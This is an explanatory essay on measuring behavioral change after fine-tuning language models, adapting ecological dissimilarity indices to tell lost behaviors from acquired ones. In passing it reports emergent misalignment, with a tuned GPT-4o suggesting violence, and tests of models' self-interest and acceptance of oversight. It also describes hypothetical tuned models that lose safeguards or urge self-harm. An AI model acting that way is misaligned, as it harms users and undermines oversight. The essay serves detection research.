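# Telling lost behaviors from acquired behaviors after fine-tuning

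## Why a smaller gap between two models is ambiguous

Fine-tuning is the further training of a working language model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Businesses fine-tune general models for customer service, legal research or medical triage, and providers update the models behind their products without changing the names. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that each such change alters a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and so can change its behavior anywhere, including well outside the task that motivated the update.

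*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual stages of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. Preference training normally follows. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people preferred one to the other, and adjust the model toward the preferred kind.

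To find out what fine-tuning did, one compares the start model, as it was before, with the tuned model, which is the same model afterwards. Often a third model comes into it, one that stays unchanged while the other is in training. This is the reference model. It may be a model to imitate, such as a larger one whose answers served as the training examples, or a model to avoid, such as one that gives harmful advice. (In preference training the phrase "reference policy" has a different meaning: a frozen copy of the start model itself.)

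A behavior is a specified kind of response that a model gives or does not give under stated test conditions. Examples are refusing a dangerous request, declining an option that would expand the model's own resources, and accepting an operator's decision to stop it. Kaplan tests for the last two. A behavioral profile is the list of behaviors that a model shows on a fixed test, or the rate at which it shows each of them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) builds a profile from the rates of eight undesirable behaviors, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The list is simpler because each behavior is either on it or off it, and it is enough to show the problem.

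The gap is the dissimilarity between a model's profile and the reference model's profile. If the gap shrinks after fine-tuning, that shows only that the two profiles have become more alike. The model may have stopped doing things that the reference never did, started doing things that the reference does, or both.

### Measuring the gap

A common way to put a number on the gap is Sørensen dissimilarity, which goes back to work that Lee Dice and Thorvald Sørensen published independently in the 1940s. It needs three counts. Let *a* be the number of behaviors that both models show, *b* the number that only the model under study shows, and *c* the number that only the reference shows. Then

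gap = (*b* + *c*) / (2*a* + *b* + *c*).

The numerator is the number of mismatches. The denominator is the combined length of the two lists, in which *a* is counted twice because each shared behavior appears on both. The result is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

The formula excludes behaviors that neither model shows. This is sensible for open-ended lists, because a tester could otherwise make any two models look as similar as they liked by adding behaviors that both lack, such as answering tax questions in verse.

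In an invented example, the start model shows 12 behaviors and the reference model shows 10, with 6 in common. So *a* = 6, *b* = 6 and *c* = 4, and the gap is 10/22, or 0.455. If the gap falls to one third after fine-tuning, at least three quite different sets of changes could have produced the drop.

| What fine-tuning did | *a* | *b* | *c* | Behaviors the model now shows | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
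| Nothing (the start model) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 10/22 = 0.455 |
| Dropped four behaviors that the reference lacks | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6/18 = 0.333 |
| Acquired two behaviors that the reference has | 8 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 8/24 = 0.333 |
| Dropped two and acquired one | 7 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7/21 = 0.333 |

The gap is the same to the last decimal, although one tuned model shows 8 behaviors and another 14.

Two acquisitions narrow the gap as much as four losses because of how each change affects the combined length of the lists. Losing a behavior that the reference lacks removes one mismatch and shortens the combined lists by one, so a single loss takes the gap from 10/22 to 9/21, or 0.429. Acquiring a behavior that the reference already has also removes one mismatch but lengthens the combined lists by one, so the gap falls further, to 9/23, or 0.391. In this example, one acquisition can replace exactly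 two losses on any route that ends at a gap of one third.

Fine-tuning can also widen the gap. If the start model loses a behavior that it shared with the reference, the gap rises to 11/21, or 0.524; if it acquires one that the reference lacks, the gap rises to 11/23, or 0.478. Changes that widen the gap can cancel changes that narrow it, so an unchanged gap is not evidence that the model is unchanged. For example, a model that loses one shared behavior and acquires a different one from the reference's list ends up with *a* = 6, *b* = 6 and *c* = 4, the same counts it started with.

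One minus the gap is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Here, recall is the fraction of the reference's behaviors that the tuned model shows, and precision is the fraction of the tuned model's behaviors that the reference shows. The model that dropped four behaviors has a recall of 6/10 and a precision of 6/8. The model that acquired two has a recall of 8/10 and a precision of 8/14. The harmonic mean is two thirds in both cases, so averaging loses the information that distinguishes the two models.

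### A model to imitate, a model to avoid

Suppose first that the reference is a model to imitate. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", which is called distillation, and then measure how close the student has come. The student that dropped four behaviors shows 6 of the teacher's 10, the same as before training. It has learned only what to leave out. That may be fine if it dropped verbal tics, but a developer who wanted it to pick up more of the teacher's habits has gained none. The student that acquired two behaviors now shows 8 of the 10, but it has also kept all its old quirks.

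Similarity of output is also a poor guide because a student model can match its teacher's main answers and still behave differently. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) notes that a medical assistant may keep the teacher's main answer but omit the cautions around it, or a company chatbot may get the same facts right but differ in what it refuses. Hasan distilled students from Qwen and Llama teachers. For Qwen, the average similarity in meaning between student and teacher answers rose from 0.788 to 0.862. When a second model had to pick the teacher's answer from a pair, its advantage over guessing fell from 0.158 to 0.081, so the student had become harder to tell from its teacher but was still distinguishable. We can't tell from either figure whether the student got closer by losing its own habits or by acquiring the teacher's.

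*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the ambiguity arises in practice, through an experiment with a start model, a tuned model and a reference. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling customer-service tasks with software tools. On their overall measure of tool-use similarity, the model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The convergence was specific to the teacher, which is good evidence that the training data caused it.

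One of the three components of that measure concerns optional tools. To cancel a flight, every successful model must call the cancellation tool, but some models also look up the reservation first. Yang and colleagues count two models as agreeing on an optional tool if both use it or both skip it. The tuned model's agreement with Claude on this component rose from 0.55 to 0.60, but we can't tell from the average whether it dropped tools that Claude skips or adopted tools that Claude uses, because either change on the same task raises the score by the same amount.

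When Yang and colleagues measured the same component against R1, it fell from 0.58 to 0.41. Simple arithmetic on the published averages, though not a result they report, gives a minimum number of reversed decisions. Each decision that the model reverses changes its agreement with R1 by one, up or down. If the tasks and the lists of optional tools stayed the same throughout, a fall of 0.17 requires at least 17 reversals in every 100 decisions. Similarity to Claude rose by a net of only 5 decisions in 100, so at least 11 reversals went toward Claude and at least 6 went away from it.

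The reference can also be a model to avoid. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) proposes screening fine-tuned models along the direction that separates a misaligned model's internal activity from an aligned one's. Comparing behaviors can serve the same purpose. In the running example, suppose the 6 shared behaviors are ordinary skills such as following formatting instructions, the 6 that only the start model shows include refusals and safety warnings, and the 4 that only the reference shows include encouraging users to hurt themselves.

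A tuned model that has dropped four of the start model's behaviors may have lost its refusals and warnings. It will help with a dangerous request that it used to refuse, but it has not started volunteering harm unprompted. A tuned model that has acquired two of the reference's behaviors may still refuse everything it refused before, yet urge self-harm in reply to an innocent question. Both outcomes are bad, and measured by the gap, they are equally bad, but they probably call for different repairs. If the model lost behaviors, a developer would want to restore particular safeguards. If it acquired them, the safeguards are still in place, so the developer would look for the training data that taught the new behavior.

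The gap can also shrink by the same amount without the tuned model becoming any more dangerous, if the four behaviors it dropped were mannerisms it didn't share with the dangerous reference, such as ending every answer with a question. Sorting changes into losses and acquisitions therefore helps only if someone then checks which behaviors changed.

Summary scores hide other information besides direction. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions of alignment, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, self-interest and acceptance of oversight, while the overall score did not change. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers could differ widely in their profiles across the eight behaviors. Reporting each dimension separately reveals these differences, but it is not enough to make the gap between two models unambiguous, because computing the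 distance between their profiles again reduces them to a single number.

### Value drift and emergent misalignment

The distinction between lost and acquired behaviors matters for two changes that worry people who fine-tune models. One is value drift, a change during training in the values or stances a model expresses. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of a model asked, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Its answer is neutral before the later stages of training and supports immigration afterwards.

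Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on narrow, usually harmful, data. Domingues and colleagues also require the misbehavior to be a real change in conduct rather than a loss of competence that garbles the answers. In the original case, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it then suggested violence as a way to make quick money in response to questions unrelated to programming.

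### The same problem in ecology

Ecologists have faced the same ambiguity for decades. They compare sites by their lists of species, often with the same Sørensen formula, and call it biotic homogenization when the lists become more similar over time. *Temporal changes in spatial variation* (Tatsumi, Iritani and Cadotte, 2021) describes how sites become more similar both when rare species, present in only a few places, die out across the region and when species spread to sites that lacked them. *What is the future of biotic homogenization?* (Rosenblad, 2016) describes homogenization as combining the extinction of local "losers" and the introduction of foreign "winners".

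iDiv (2024), a German biodiversity research centre, reported on an analysis of 527 datasets in which sites that became more alike did so largely because species spread to more of them. For example, the Louisiana crawfish, native to northern Mexico and the southeastern United States, now thrives in German fresh water. The same analysis found that sites were about as likely to grow apart as to grow alike, and that no net change was the most common outcome. But no net change can result from two large changes that cancel out. Tatsumi and colleagues note that a disturbance may wipe out widespread species, which makes sites differ more, while the same new species colonize every site, which makes the sites differ less.

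Comparing models closely resembles comparing forests, except that two forests both change over the years while a reference model stays fixed, which makes changes easier to track. Ecologists have formulas that divide a single gap into turnover, where different species replace one another, and nestedness, where one species list is a subset of the other. Separate formulas divide a change in the gap into the parts due to losses and gains.

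## Turnover and nestedness, and what they cannot show

The difference between turnover and nestedness matters to someone who can protect only one of two forests. Protecting the richer forest saves every beetle species if the poorer one has none of its own (nestedness), but not if each has species that the other lacks (turnover). Sørensen dissimilarity can be the same in both cases.

Andrés Baselga, a zoologist at the University of Santiago de Compostela, set out to separate the two. Baselga (2010), in *Partitioning the turnover and nestedness components of beta diversity*, divided the dissimilarity into turnover and nestedness, which he attributed to two "antithetic processes", species replacement and species loss. (Beta diversity is the ecologists' term for variation in species from site to site.) With *a*, *b* and *c* as before, the two parts are

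turnover = min(*b*, *c*) / (*a* + min(*b*, *c*))

nestedness = Sørensen dissimilarity − turnover.

The term min(*b*, *c*) is the smaller of the two counts of unshared items. It is the number of swaps we can form by pairing off unshared items, one from each list. The denominator, *a* + min(*b*, *c*), is the length of the shorter list. Turnover is therefore the fraction of the shorter list that is missing from the longer one. It is 0 when the longer list contains all of the shorter one and 1 when the lists have nothing in common. The index is much older than the partition, and ecologists usually call it Simpson dissimilarity, after a 1943 paper by the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson.

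Nestedness is whatever is left of the dissimilarity. Written out, it equals

|*b* − *c*| / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) × *a* / (*a* + min(*b*, *c*)).

The first factor is the difference between the lists' lengths divided by their combined length. The second is the fraction of the shorter list that also appears on the longer one. Nestedness is large only if one list is much shorter than the other and most of its items also appear on the longer one.

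In the running example, the reference has the shorter list, and 4 of its 10 behaviors are missing from the start model, so turnover is 0.400. The gap is 0.455, which leaves 0.055 for nestedness. Turnover is nearly nine tenths of the gap, so the models differ mainly because each has behaviors the other lacks, and only slightly because one has more behaviors.

The formula counts a "replacement" when one behavior is lost and another is gained, even if the two are unrelated. For example, if a model stops warning about drug doses and starts answering in verse, the formula counts one replacement.

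The partition can also be written in terms of precision and recall. Turnover is one minus the larger of precision and recall, and nestedness is that larger value minus the F1 score. For the start model, recall is 0.600, precision is 0.500 and F1 is 0.545, so turnover is again 0.400 and nestedness is again 0.055.

### Testing the partition on losses and gains

This example leaves out the reference model and compares a start model directly with its tuned version. If the start model shows 12 behaviors and the tuned model shows only 8 of them, then *a* = 8, *b* = 4 and *c* = 0, and the dissimilarity is 4/20, or 0.20. Turnover is 0 because the start model also shows every behavior the tuned model shows, so the whole 0.20 is nestedness.

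In the reverse case, a model starts with those 8 behaviors and acquires the other 4. Then *b* = 0 and *c* = 4, and the result is again 0.20, all of it nestedness. The two results must match because swapping *b* and *c* changes neither min(*b*, *c*) nor |*b* − *c*|.

A model that starts with 10 behaviors and swaps 2 of them for 2 new ones has a dissimilarity of 0.20 from its earlier self, all of it turnover. The partition therefore separates replacement from one-sided change, but it doesn't show whether a one-sided change is a loss or a gain.

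Baselga's association of nestedness with loss can mislead here. An ecologist who surveys two islands once can't see how they changed over time. If the small island's species all live on the big one, the small island may have lost species or may never have received them, so "loss" is a hypothesis about history. Someone who tests a model before and after fine-tuning knows the history, so *b* is the number of lost behaviors and *c* is the number acquired. Converting these counts into turnover and nestedness discards the distinction between losses and gains, which is why ecologists with dated surveys also use formulas that keep the two separate.

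The partition might still be useful for the gap to a reference model, where losses and gains are harder to see. The table shows the partition for the routes from the running example, which all end at a gap of one third.

| What fine-tuning did | *a* | *b* | *c* | Gap | Turnover | Nestedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the start model) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.455 | 0.400 | 0.055 |
| Dropped four behaviors that the reference lacks | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
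| Acquired two behaviors that the reference has | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| Dropped two and acquired one | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.033 |

Turnover falls and nestedness rises both when a model only loses behaviors and when it only gains them. Nestedness rises more for the model that only gained behaviors, so treating a rise in nestedness as a sign of loss would misidentify which model lost behaviors.

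Turnover always measures the unmatched share of the shorter list, and fine-tuning can change which list is shorter. At the start, the reference has the shorter list, with 4 of its 10 behaviors unmatched. After the four losses, the tuned model has the shorter list, with 2 of its 8 behaviors unmatched. If the model instead makes the two acquisitions, the reference still has the shorter list, with 2 of its 10 behaviors unmatched. Nestedness depends partly on the difference in length, which is 2 behaviors after the losses and 4 after the acquisitions.

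The numbers in the table differ from route to route, but no general rule lets us infer the route from them. Suppose one tuned model loses all 6 behaviors that the reference lacks, plus one that it shared. It now shows 5 behaviors, all shared with the reference, so *a* = 5, *b* = 0 and *c* = 5. Another tuned model loses nothing, acquires the 4 reference behaviors it lacked and picks up 4 more that the reference doesn't have. It shows 20 behaviors, including all 10 of the reference's, so *a* = 10, *b* = 10 and *c* = 0. For both models the gap is 0.333, turnover is 0 and nestedness is 0.333. Yet if the reference is a harmful model, the first tuned model has half of its bad behaviors and the second has all of them.

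### A rival partition

Baselga's method became very popular. Šizling, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematically and biologically consistent framework for presence–absence pairwise indices*, counted 4,160 citations of the 2010 paper by September 2025, most of them from empirical studies. The method also started an ongoing debate that matters to anyone who wants to apply it to models.

Schmera and Podani (2011) objected early on, in *Comments on separating components of beta diversity*, that nestedness is the difference between two fractions with different denominators. *Measuring fractions of beta diversity and their relationships to nestedness* (Carvalho, Cardoso and colleagues, 2013) gives a compact example. With *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, Sørensen dissimilarity is 7/13 and turnover is 2/5, so nestedness is 9/65. The 13 is the combined length of both lists and the 5 is the length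 of the shorter one, so 9/65 is not a number of species out of any total. The running example has the same problem. Its nestedness of 0.055 is 3/55, but neither 3 nor 55 is a count of behaviors.

János Podani and Dénes Schmera proposed an alternative in 2011, as Carvalho and colleagues did independently. It uses Jaccard dissimilarity, (*b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*), which counts each shared item once instead of twice. They split it into

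replacement = 2 min(*b*, *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

richness difference = |*b* − *c*| / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

Richness is the number of species at a site, or here the number of behaviors on a list. The start model and the reference show 16 different behaviors between them, and 10 of these appear in only one of the two. Eight of the 10 form four swaps, each pairing a behavior found only in the start model with one found only in the reference. The other 2 are extra behaviors in the start model. Replacement is therefore 8/16 and richness difference is 2/16, where every number is a count of behaviors.

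Baselga's 2012 reply, *The relationship between species replacement, dissimilarity derived from nestedness, and nestedness*, argued that a measure of replacement should divide the number of replaced species by the number that could have been replaced. Dividing by all the species present, as the rival method does, makes replacement look too small and richness difference too large. The reply also introduced a Jaccard version of the original method, with turnover equal to 2 min(*b*, *c*) / (*a* + 2 min(*b*, *c*)). For the running example, this version gives a turnover of 0.571 and a nestedness of 0.054, while the rival gives a replacement of 0.500 and a richness difference of 0.125.

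The two methods' results differ most when the lists share no behaviors. For example, if one model has 6 behaviors and the other has 4, then *a* = 0, *b* = 6 and *c* = 4, and Jaccard dissimilarity is 1.

| Method (Jaccard form) | Part due to replacement | Remaining part |
|---|---|---|
| Baselga | 8/8 = 1.0 | Nestedness: 0 |
| Podani and Schmera | 8/10 = 0.8 | Richness difference: 2/10 = 0.2 |

Baselga's method and Podani and Schmera's method differ in what the second component is meant to measure. Baselga's measures nestedness, so it is zero when two models share no behaviors, because a list cannot be a subset of another if they share no items. Podani and Schmera's measures the difference in the number of behaviors, so it is still above zero if one model has more behaviors than the other.

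Carvalho and colleagues tried to settle it by simulation. In one of three scenarios, a community of 100 species had one species replaced and three lost without replacement at each of 25 steps. By the last step, only 25 species remained, all of them newcomers. Baselga's nestedness rose and then fell back to zero. The Sørensen version peaks at about 0.23 around step 18 (calculated here from their set-up, as they plot the curve but do not state these figures). At the end, Baselga's method attributes all the dissimilarity to replacement, although the community is a quarter of its former size. The rival method gives 0.4 for replacement and 0.6 for richness difference.

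Carvalho and colleagues also tested the methods on insects, spiders and other arthropods found only in the Azores. On Terceira Island, native forest sites had an average of 7.8 of these species, compared with 1.6 to 2.6 in exotic forest and pasture. The rival to Baselga's method showed significant differences in both replacement and richness difference across the four types of land. Land use explained 39% of the variation in richness difference and 23% of the variation in replacement. Baselga's method showed a significant difference in turnover but not in nestedness. Carvalho and colleagues concluded that Baselga's method had missed a local extinction.

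The simulation is good evidence that Baselga's nestedness doesn't measure how many species a site has lost. It is weaker evidence that the method is wrong, because the simulation requires nestedness to keep rising as losses accumulate, and Baselga never defined it to do that. Baselga and Leprieur (2015), in *Comparing methods to separate components of beta diversity*, replied that the rival method's second component includes every difference in richness, while Baselga's nestedness includes only the differences that come from nested lists. They also argued that only Baselga's turnover is independent of differences in richness.

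Suppose the start model in the running example picks up 10 more behaviors that the reference lacks, so that *b* rises from 6 to 16. The reference still has 4 behaviors that the model doesn't show. Baselga's turnover stays at 0.400, while the rival measure of replacement drops from 8/16 to 8/26, or 0.308, even though the four swaps are the same. But Baselga's turnover is independent only of additions to the longer list. Carvalho and colleagues point out that adding one unshared species to the site with fewer species changes it, in their example from 2/7 to 4/9 in the Jaccard version.

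For model profiles, the rival partition into replacement and richness difference seems easier to explain, because its parts are counts over a common total. But it doesn't show direction any better. It also uses |*b* − *c*|, so a model that goes from 12 behaviors to 8 scores the same as one that goes from 8 to 12. When a model is compared with the reference, replacement falls and richness difference rises whether the model drops four behaviors (to 0.333 and 0.167) or acquires two (to 0.250 and 0.250). The models with 5 and 20 behaviors again get identical scores, 0 for replacement and 0.5 for richness difference.

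### The case against partitioning at all

Šizling and colleagues reject both methods, mainly because the aspects of a comparison inherently constrain one another, so subtracting one index from another cannot isolate a single aspect. They draw an analogy to Ohm's law, in which current depends on voltage and resistance, but physicists do not subtract current from voltage to find the part "due to" resistance. They recommend reporting two plain indices, such as Jaccard similarity and Simpson dissimilarity, together with the number of species. They also interpret the Simpson index, which Baselga calls turnover, as a reversed measure of nestedness, because it is lowest when one list contains the other.

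In one reanalysis, Šizling and colleagues examined central European plants around the time when farming arrived, between 5,900 and 5,700 years ago. Under Baselga's method, turnover stayed at 0.33 and nestedness fell from 0.10 to 0. The sites had become equally rich in species, but these two values are consistent with either rich sites losing species or poor sites gaining them. The average number of species per site rose from 27 to 32, which shows that the poor sites gained species. Šizling and colleagues calculate that the poorer site in a pair went from about 23 species to 32, and the richer from about 31 to 32.

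Their other example is less convincing as an objection to Baselga, but it contains a useful warning. In worldwide data on trees, turnover fell from about 0.68 to 0.48 as the temperature anomaly increased, and nestedness rose from about 0.11 to 0.32. Šizling and colleagues take this to mean that, read in Baselga's way, the communities were becoming more alike. But total dissimilarity showed no trend, which a careful user of the method would have noticed. Their reconstruction does show that the number of shared species stayed constant while the richer list got longer and the poorer one shorter. Turnover between two models could likewise fall without the models sharing any more behaviors.

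It is worth reporting the number of items, as Šizling and colleagues advise. The tuned models with 5 and 20 behaviors have the same Jaccard similarity to the reference (0.5) and the same Simpson dissimilarity (0). The ratio of the shorter list to the longer, another index they suggest, is also 0.5 for both, so only the lengths distinguish the two models. But the lengths show only the net change, since a model that loses 5 behaviors and acquires 5 others has a list as long as before.

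### Nestedness in a pair and nestedness across many sites

Before 2010, the word "nestedness" already referred to a pattern across a whole set of sites. As Šizling and colleagues recount, ecologists in the 1980s noticed that the species on mountain ridges with few species almost always lived on the richer ridges too, and suspected that extinction had removed species in a regular order. *Nestedness in complex networks* (Mariani, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes the same structure in networks as different as pollination and world trade, where poorly connected members tend to interact with a subset of the partners of better connected ones.

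Baselga's nestedness component measures an amount of dissimilarity between two lists, so it can be small even when one list is perfectly nested in the other. A list of 9 behaviors inside a list of 10 gives 0.053, while a list of 2 inside a list of 10 gives 0.667, although both are perfectly nested. Two identical lists give 0 because they have no dissimilarity. Baselga himself distinguished this component from nestedness in his 2012 reply, and recommended separate measures for the pattern across sites.

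Twenty language models, for example, would form a nested pattern if we ranked them by how many behaviors they show and each model's list contained nearly every behavior on the lists below it. That would be an interesting finding about how behaviors accumulate, but comparing one tuned model with one reference could not establish it.

### Ecological measures already in use on language models

Searches in December 2026 found no published use of Baselga's partition on language model behavior, so the model calculations above, which all use invented counts, have no precedent to check against. Other ecological measures are common in language research. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) places more than 40 diversity measures, from 167 papers, in a single framework.

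Most of this work measures how varied one body of text is, usually with the Shannon index, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of each kind of item. The index rises with the number of kinds and with how evenly the items are spread among them. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) applies it to the grammar and vocabulary of two generations of language models, along with the Simpson diversity index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen items are of different kinds. Despite the shared name, this index is unrelated to Simpson dissimilarity. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) applies diversity measures to self-training, in which a model learns from its own output.

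*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that human news writing used more varied grammatical constructions than any model's, with a Shannon index of 3.342 against 3.221 to 3.284 for the models. In vocabulary, all but one model scored above the human score of 4.727.

A Shannon index is hard to interpret, so some researchers convert it into an effective number, the exponential of the index. An effective number of 3 means that the collection is as diverse as one with three equally common kinds. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses effective numbers to measure the diversity of the claims that models make about a topic, because a score twice as high then means that the claims are twice as diverse.

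The closest thing to a partition is in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), which re-examines a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues had argued that language models converge on the same answers to open-ended requests and so threaten human creativity. In their best-known example, they asked models for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

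Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses and the weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. In the original authors' data, the river had 90.2% and weaving 3.3%. The answers were concentrated on one favorite, with a long tail of rarer choices. Among the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a value near two can come from two equally popular metaphors or from one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, so the individual shares are needed to distinguish the two cases.

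They also objected to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues counted a similarity above 0.8 as convergence, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically have a similarity of about 0.11. But answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original paper reported 61.2% for its same-prompt pairs under one setting, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggests. Neither paper has a usable human baseline for how similar people's answers are, though people also often compare time to a river.

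In another experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed three scales of diversity from ecology: alpha, within each model; beta, among the models' average responses; and gamma, across all the responses pooled. They asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and measured roughly how many independent directions the responses varied in. Alpha rose from 17.4 to 28.9, beta from 6.47 to 8.14 and gamma from 43.7 to 120.2, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Beta describes how far apart the models are as a group, so it could rise because models abandoned metaphors they shared or because each took up new ones of its own.

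## Dividing a change in the gap between losses and gains

Turnover and nestedness do not show whether a site lost species or gained them. Legendre (2019), in *A temporal beta‐diversity index to identify sites that have changed*, notes that Baselga and Podani designed their indices for comparisons across space and so did not emphasize the direction of change. With *b* for the species that disappeared from a site between two surveys and *c* for those that arrived, Legendre splits the Sørensen dissimilarity between the surveys into

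losses = *b* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

gains = *c* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*).

The two parts have the same denominator, so they add up to the dissimilarity, and the larger part shows whether losses or gains dominated.

The split works equally well for a model before and after fine-tuning. In the running example, one tuned model dropped two of the start model's 12 behaviors and acquired one new one. Losses are 2/23, or 0.087, and gains are 1/23, or 0.043. Legendre also plots each site as a point, with losses on one axis and gains on the other. Between 2005 and 2008, gains in the abundance of bottom-dwelling animals exceeded losses at 17 of 25 sites in Chesapeake Bay, and losses were larger at the other 8. A company with 25 fine-tuned versions of one model could use the same plot to find those that mostly lost behaviors.

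*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar measure to test questions. It counts the questions that a model answered correctly only before further training and those it answered correctly only afterwards, and divides each count by the total number of questions. In research on language models, this is the closest counterpart to Legendre's split.

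Neither measure includes a reference model, so neither can show whether a model has moved toward one. If a tuned model drops two behaviors the reference also shows and acquires one the reference lacks, its losses are again 0.087 and its gains 0.043, but its gap to the reference rises from 0.455 to 13/21, or 0.619. The model that dropped two behaviors the reference lacks and acquired one it shows has the same losses and gains, but its gap falls to 0.333.

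Surveys of corals at Tikus Island in Indonesia show the same limitation. The El Niño of 1982–83 warmed the sea and killed up to 90% of the corals on the reef flats. Legendre compared ten sites before and after, using lists of the species present, and found average losses of 0.77 and gains of 0.06. These numbers measure how much each site changed, but not whether the ten sites became more alike. Tatsumi and colleagues analyzed the same surveys and found that the sites had become less alike, mainly because they had lost widespread corals that they used to share. *Favites abdita*, for example, lived at all ten sites in 1981 and at none in 1983.

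### Six kinds of change between two sites

Tatsumi and colleagues connect losses and gains to the dissimilarity between sites by starting from six kinds of event that Rosenblad and Sax defined in 2017. The effect of a loss or gain on dissimilarity depends on whether the other site also has the species. *A* is the number of shared species at the first survey, and *B* is the number of unshared ones, which is *b* + *c* in the earlier notation. *G* is a scaling factor, explained below.

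| What happens to a species | Dissimilarity | Contribution per species |
|---|---|---|
| It dies out at the only site that had it | Falls | −*G*/*B* |
| It dies out at both sites | Rises | +*G*/*A* |
| It dies out at one site but survives at the other | Rises | +(*G*/*A* + *G*/*B*) |
| It is new and arrives at one site | Rises | +*G*/*B* |
| It is new and arrives at both sites | Falls | −*G*/*A* |
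| It spreads from one site to the other | Falls | −(*G*/*A* + *G*/*B*) |

Tatsumi and colleagues multiply each contribution by the number of species with that fate and add the results, which gives exactly the change in dissimilarity. A species that dies out at one site and arrives at the other counts as both a loss and a gain, and its two contributions cancel.

Sorting events this way can reveal differences that the total doesn't show. Rosenblad writes that the plants of oceanic islands have become about 3% more similar since people first settled there, and the birds about 4%. Plants became more similar mainly because people introduced the same foreign species to several islands, and birds mainly because species that lived on only one island died out. If the same kinds of events continued at the same rates, the similarity of plants would level off at about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while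 that of birds would reach about 0.7. Rosenblad calls this a thought experiment, because the rates may well change.

Fine-tuning has a similar contrast. If the model in the running example could only drop behaviors that the reference lacks, its gap could not fall below 4/16, or 0.250. If it could only acquire behaviors from the reference, the limit would be 6/26, or 0.231. The two limits are close, but the model would end up with 6 behaviors in the first case and 16 in the second.

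The scaling factor ensures that the contributions add up. With *D* for the dissimilarity at the first survey, the published formula is

*G* = *D*(1 − *D*) / [(1 − *D*)λ<sub>*A*</sub> + *D*λ<sub>*B*</sub> + 1],

where λ<sub>*A*</sub> and λ<sub>*B*</sub> are the relative changes in *A* and *B*. If *A* rises from 6 to 7, for instance, λ<sub>*A*</sub> is 1/6.

Tatsumi and colleagues interpret the numerator as a variance. If we pick an entry at random from the two lists laid end to end, it is an unshared species with probability *D*, and the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is *D*(1 − *D*). They interpret the denominator as the size of the species pool at the second survey divided by its size at the first. For Sørensen dissimilarity, the size of the pool is the combined length of the two lists.

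A little algebra makes the weights easier to use. If *S* is the combined length of the lists before the change and *S*′ the combined length afterwards, then

*G*/*B* = 2*A* / (*S* × *S*′)

*G*/*A* = 2*B* / (*S* × *S*′).

So losing an unshared species narrows the gap more when the sites have more species in common. If they have none in common, *A* is 0 and the loss has no effect, which is correct because two such sites have a dissimilarity of 1 however many species one of them loses.

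*Species Extirpation and Colonization Reveal Mixed Homogenization and Differentiation Across Terrestrial Taxa* applies the method to land species after a mining-waste dam collapsed. *Partitioning the temporal changes in abundance-based beta diversity* (Tatsumi, Iritani and Cadotte, 2022) extends the method from lists of species to abundances, which could make it suitable for profiles that record how often a model shows each behavior.

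### A reference that doesn't change

Tatsumi and colleagues built their equation for two sites that can both change. If the second "site" is a reference model, only the first can gain or lose anything. No behavior can vanish from both models or arrive in both, so two of the six kinds of event drop out. Four remain:

- The model loses a behavior that the reference lacks, which narrows the gap by *G*/*B*.
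- The model acquires a behavior that the reference has, which narrows the gap by *G*/*A* + *G*/*B*.
- The model loses a behavior that it shared with the reference, which widens the gap by *G*/*A* + *G*/*B*.
- The model acquires a behavior that the reference lacks, which widens the gap by *G*/*B*.

The first and last of these change only the number of mismatches. The other two also change the number of shared behaviors, so they have more weight.

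In the running example, the start model and the reference share 6 behaviors and have 10 mismatches, so *A* = 6, *B* = 10 and *S* = 22. For the tuned model that drops two unshared behaviors and acquires one of the reference's, the combined length falls to 21. Each loss narrows the gap by 2 × 6 / (22 × 21), or 0.026, and the acquisition narrows it by 2 × 16 / (22 × 21), or 0.069.

| Change | Number of behaviors | Contribution to the gap |
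|---|---|---|
| Lost, and the reference lacks it | 2 | −0.052 |
| Acquired, and the reference has it | 1 | −0.069 |
| Lost, and the reference has it | 0 | 0 |
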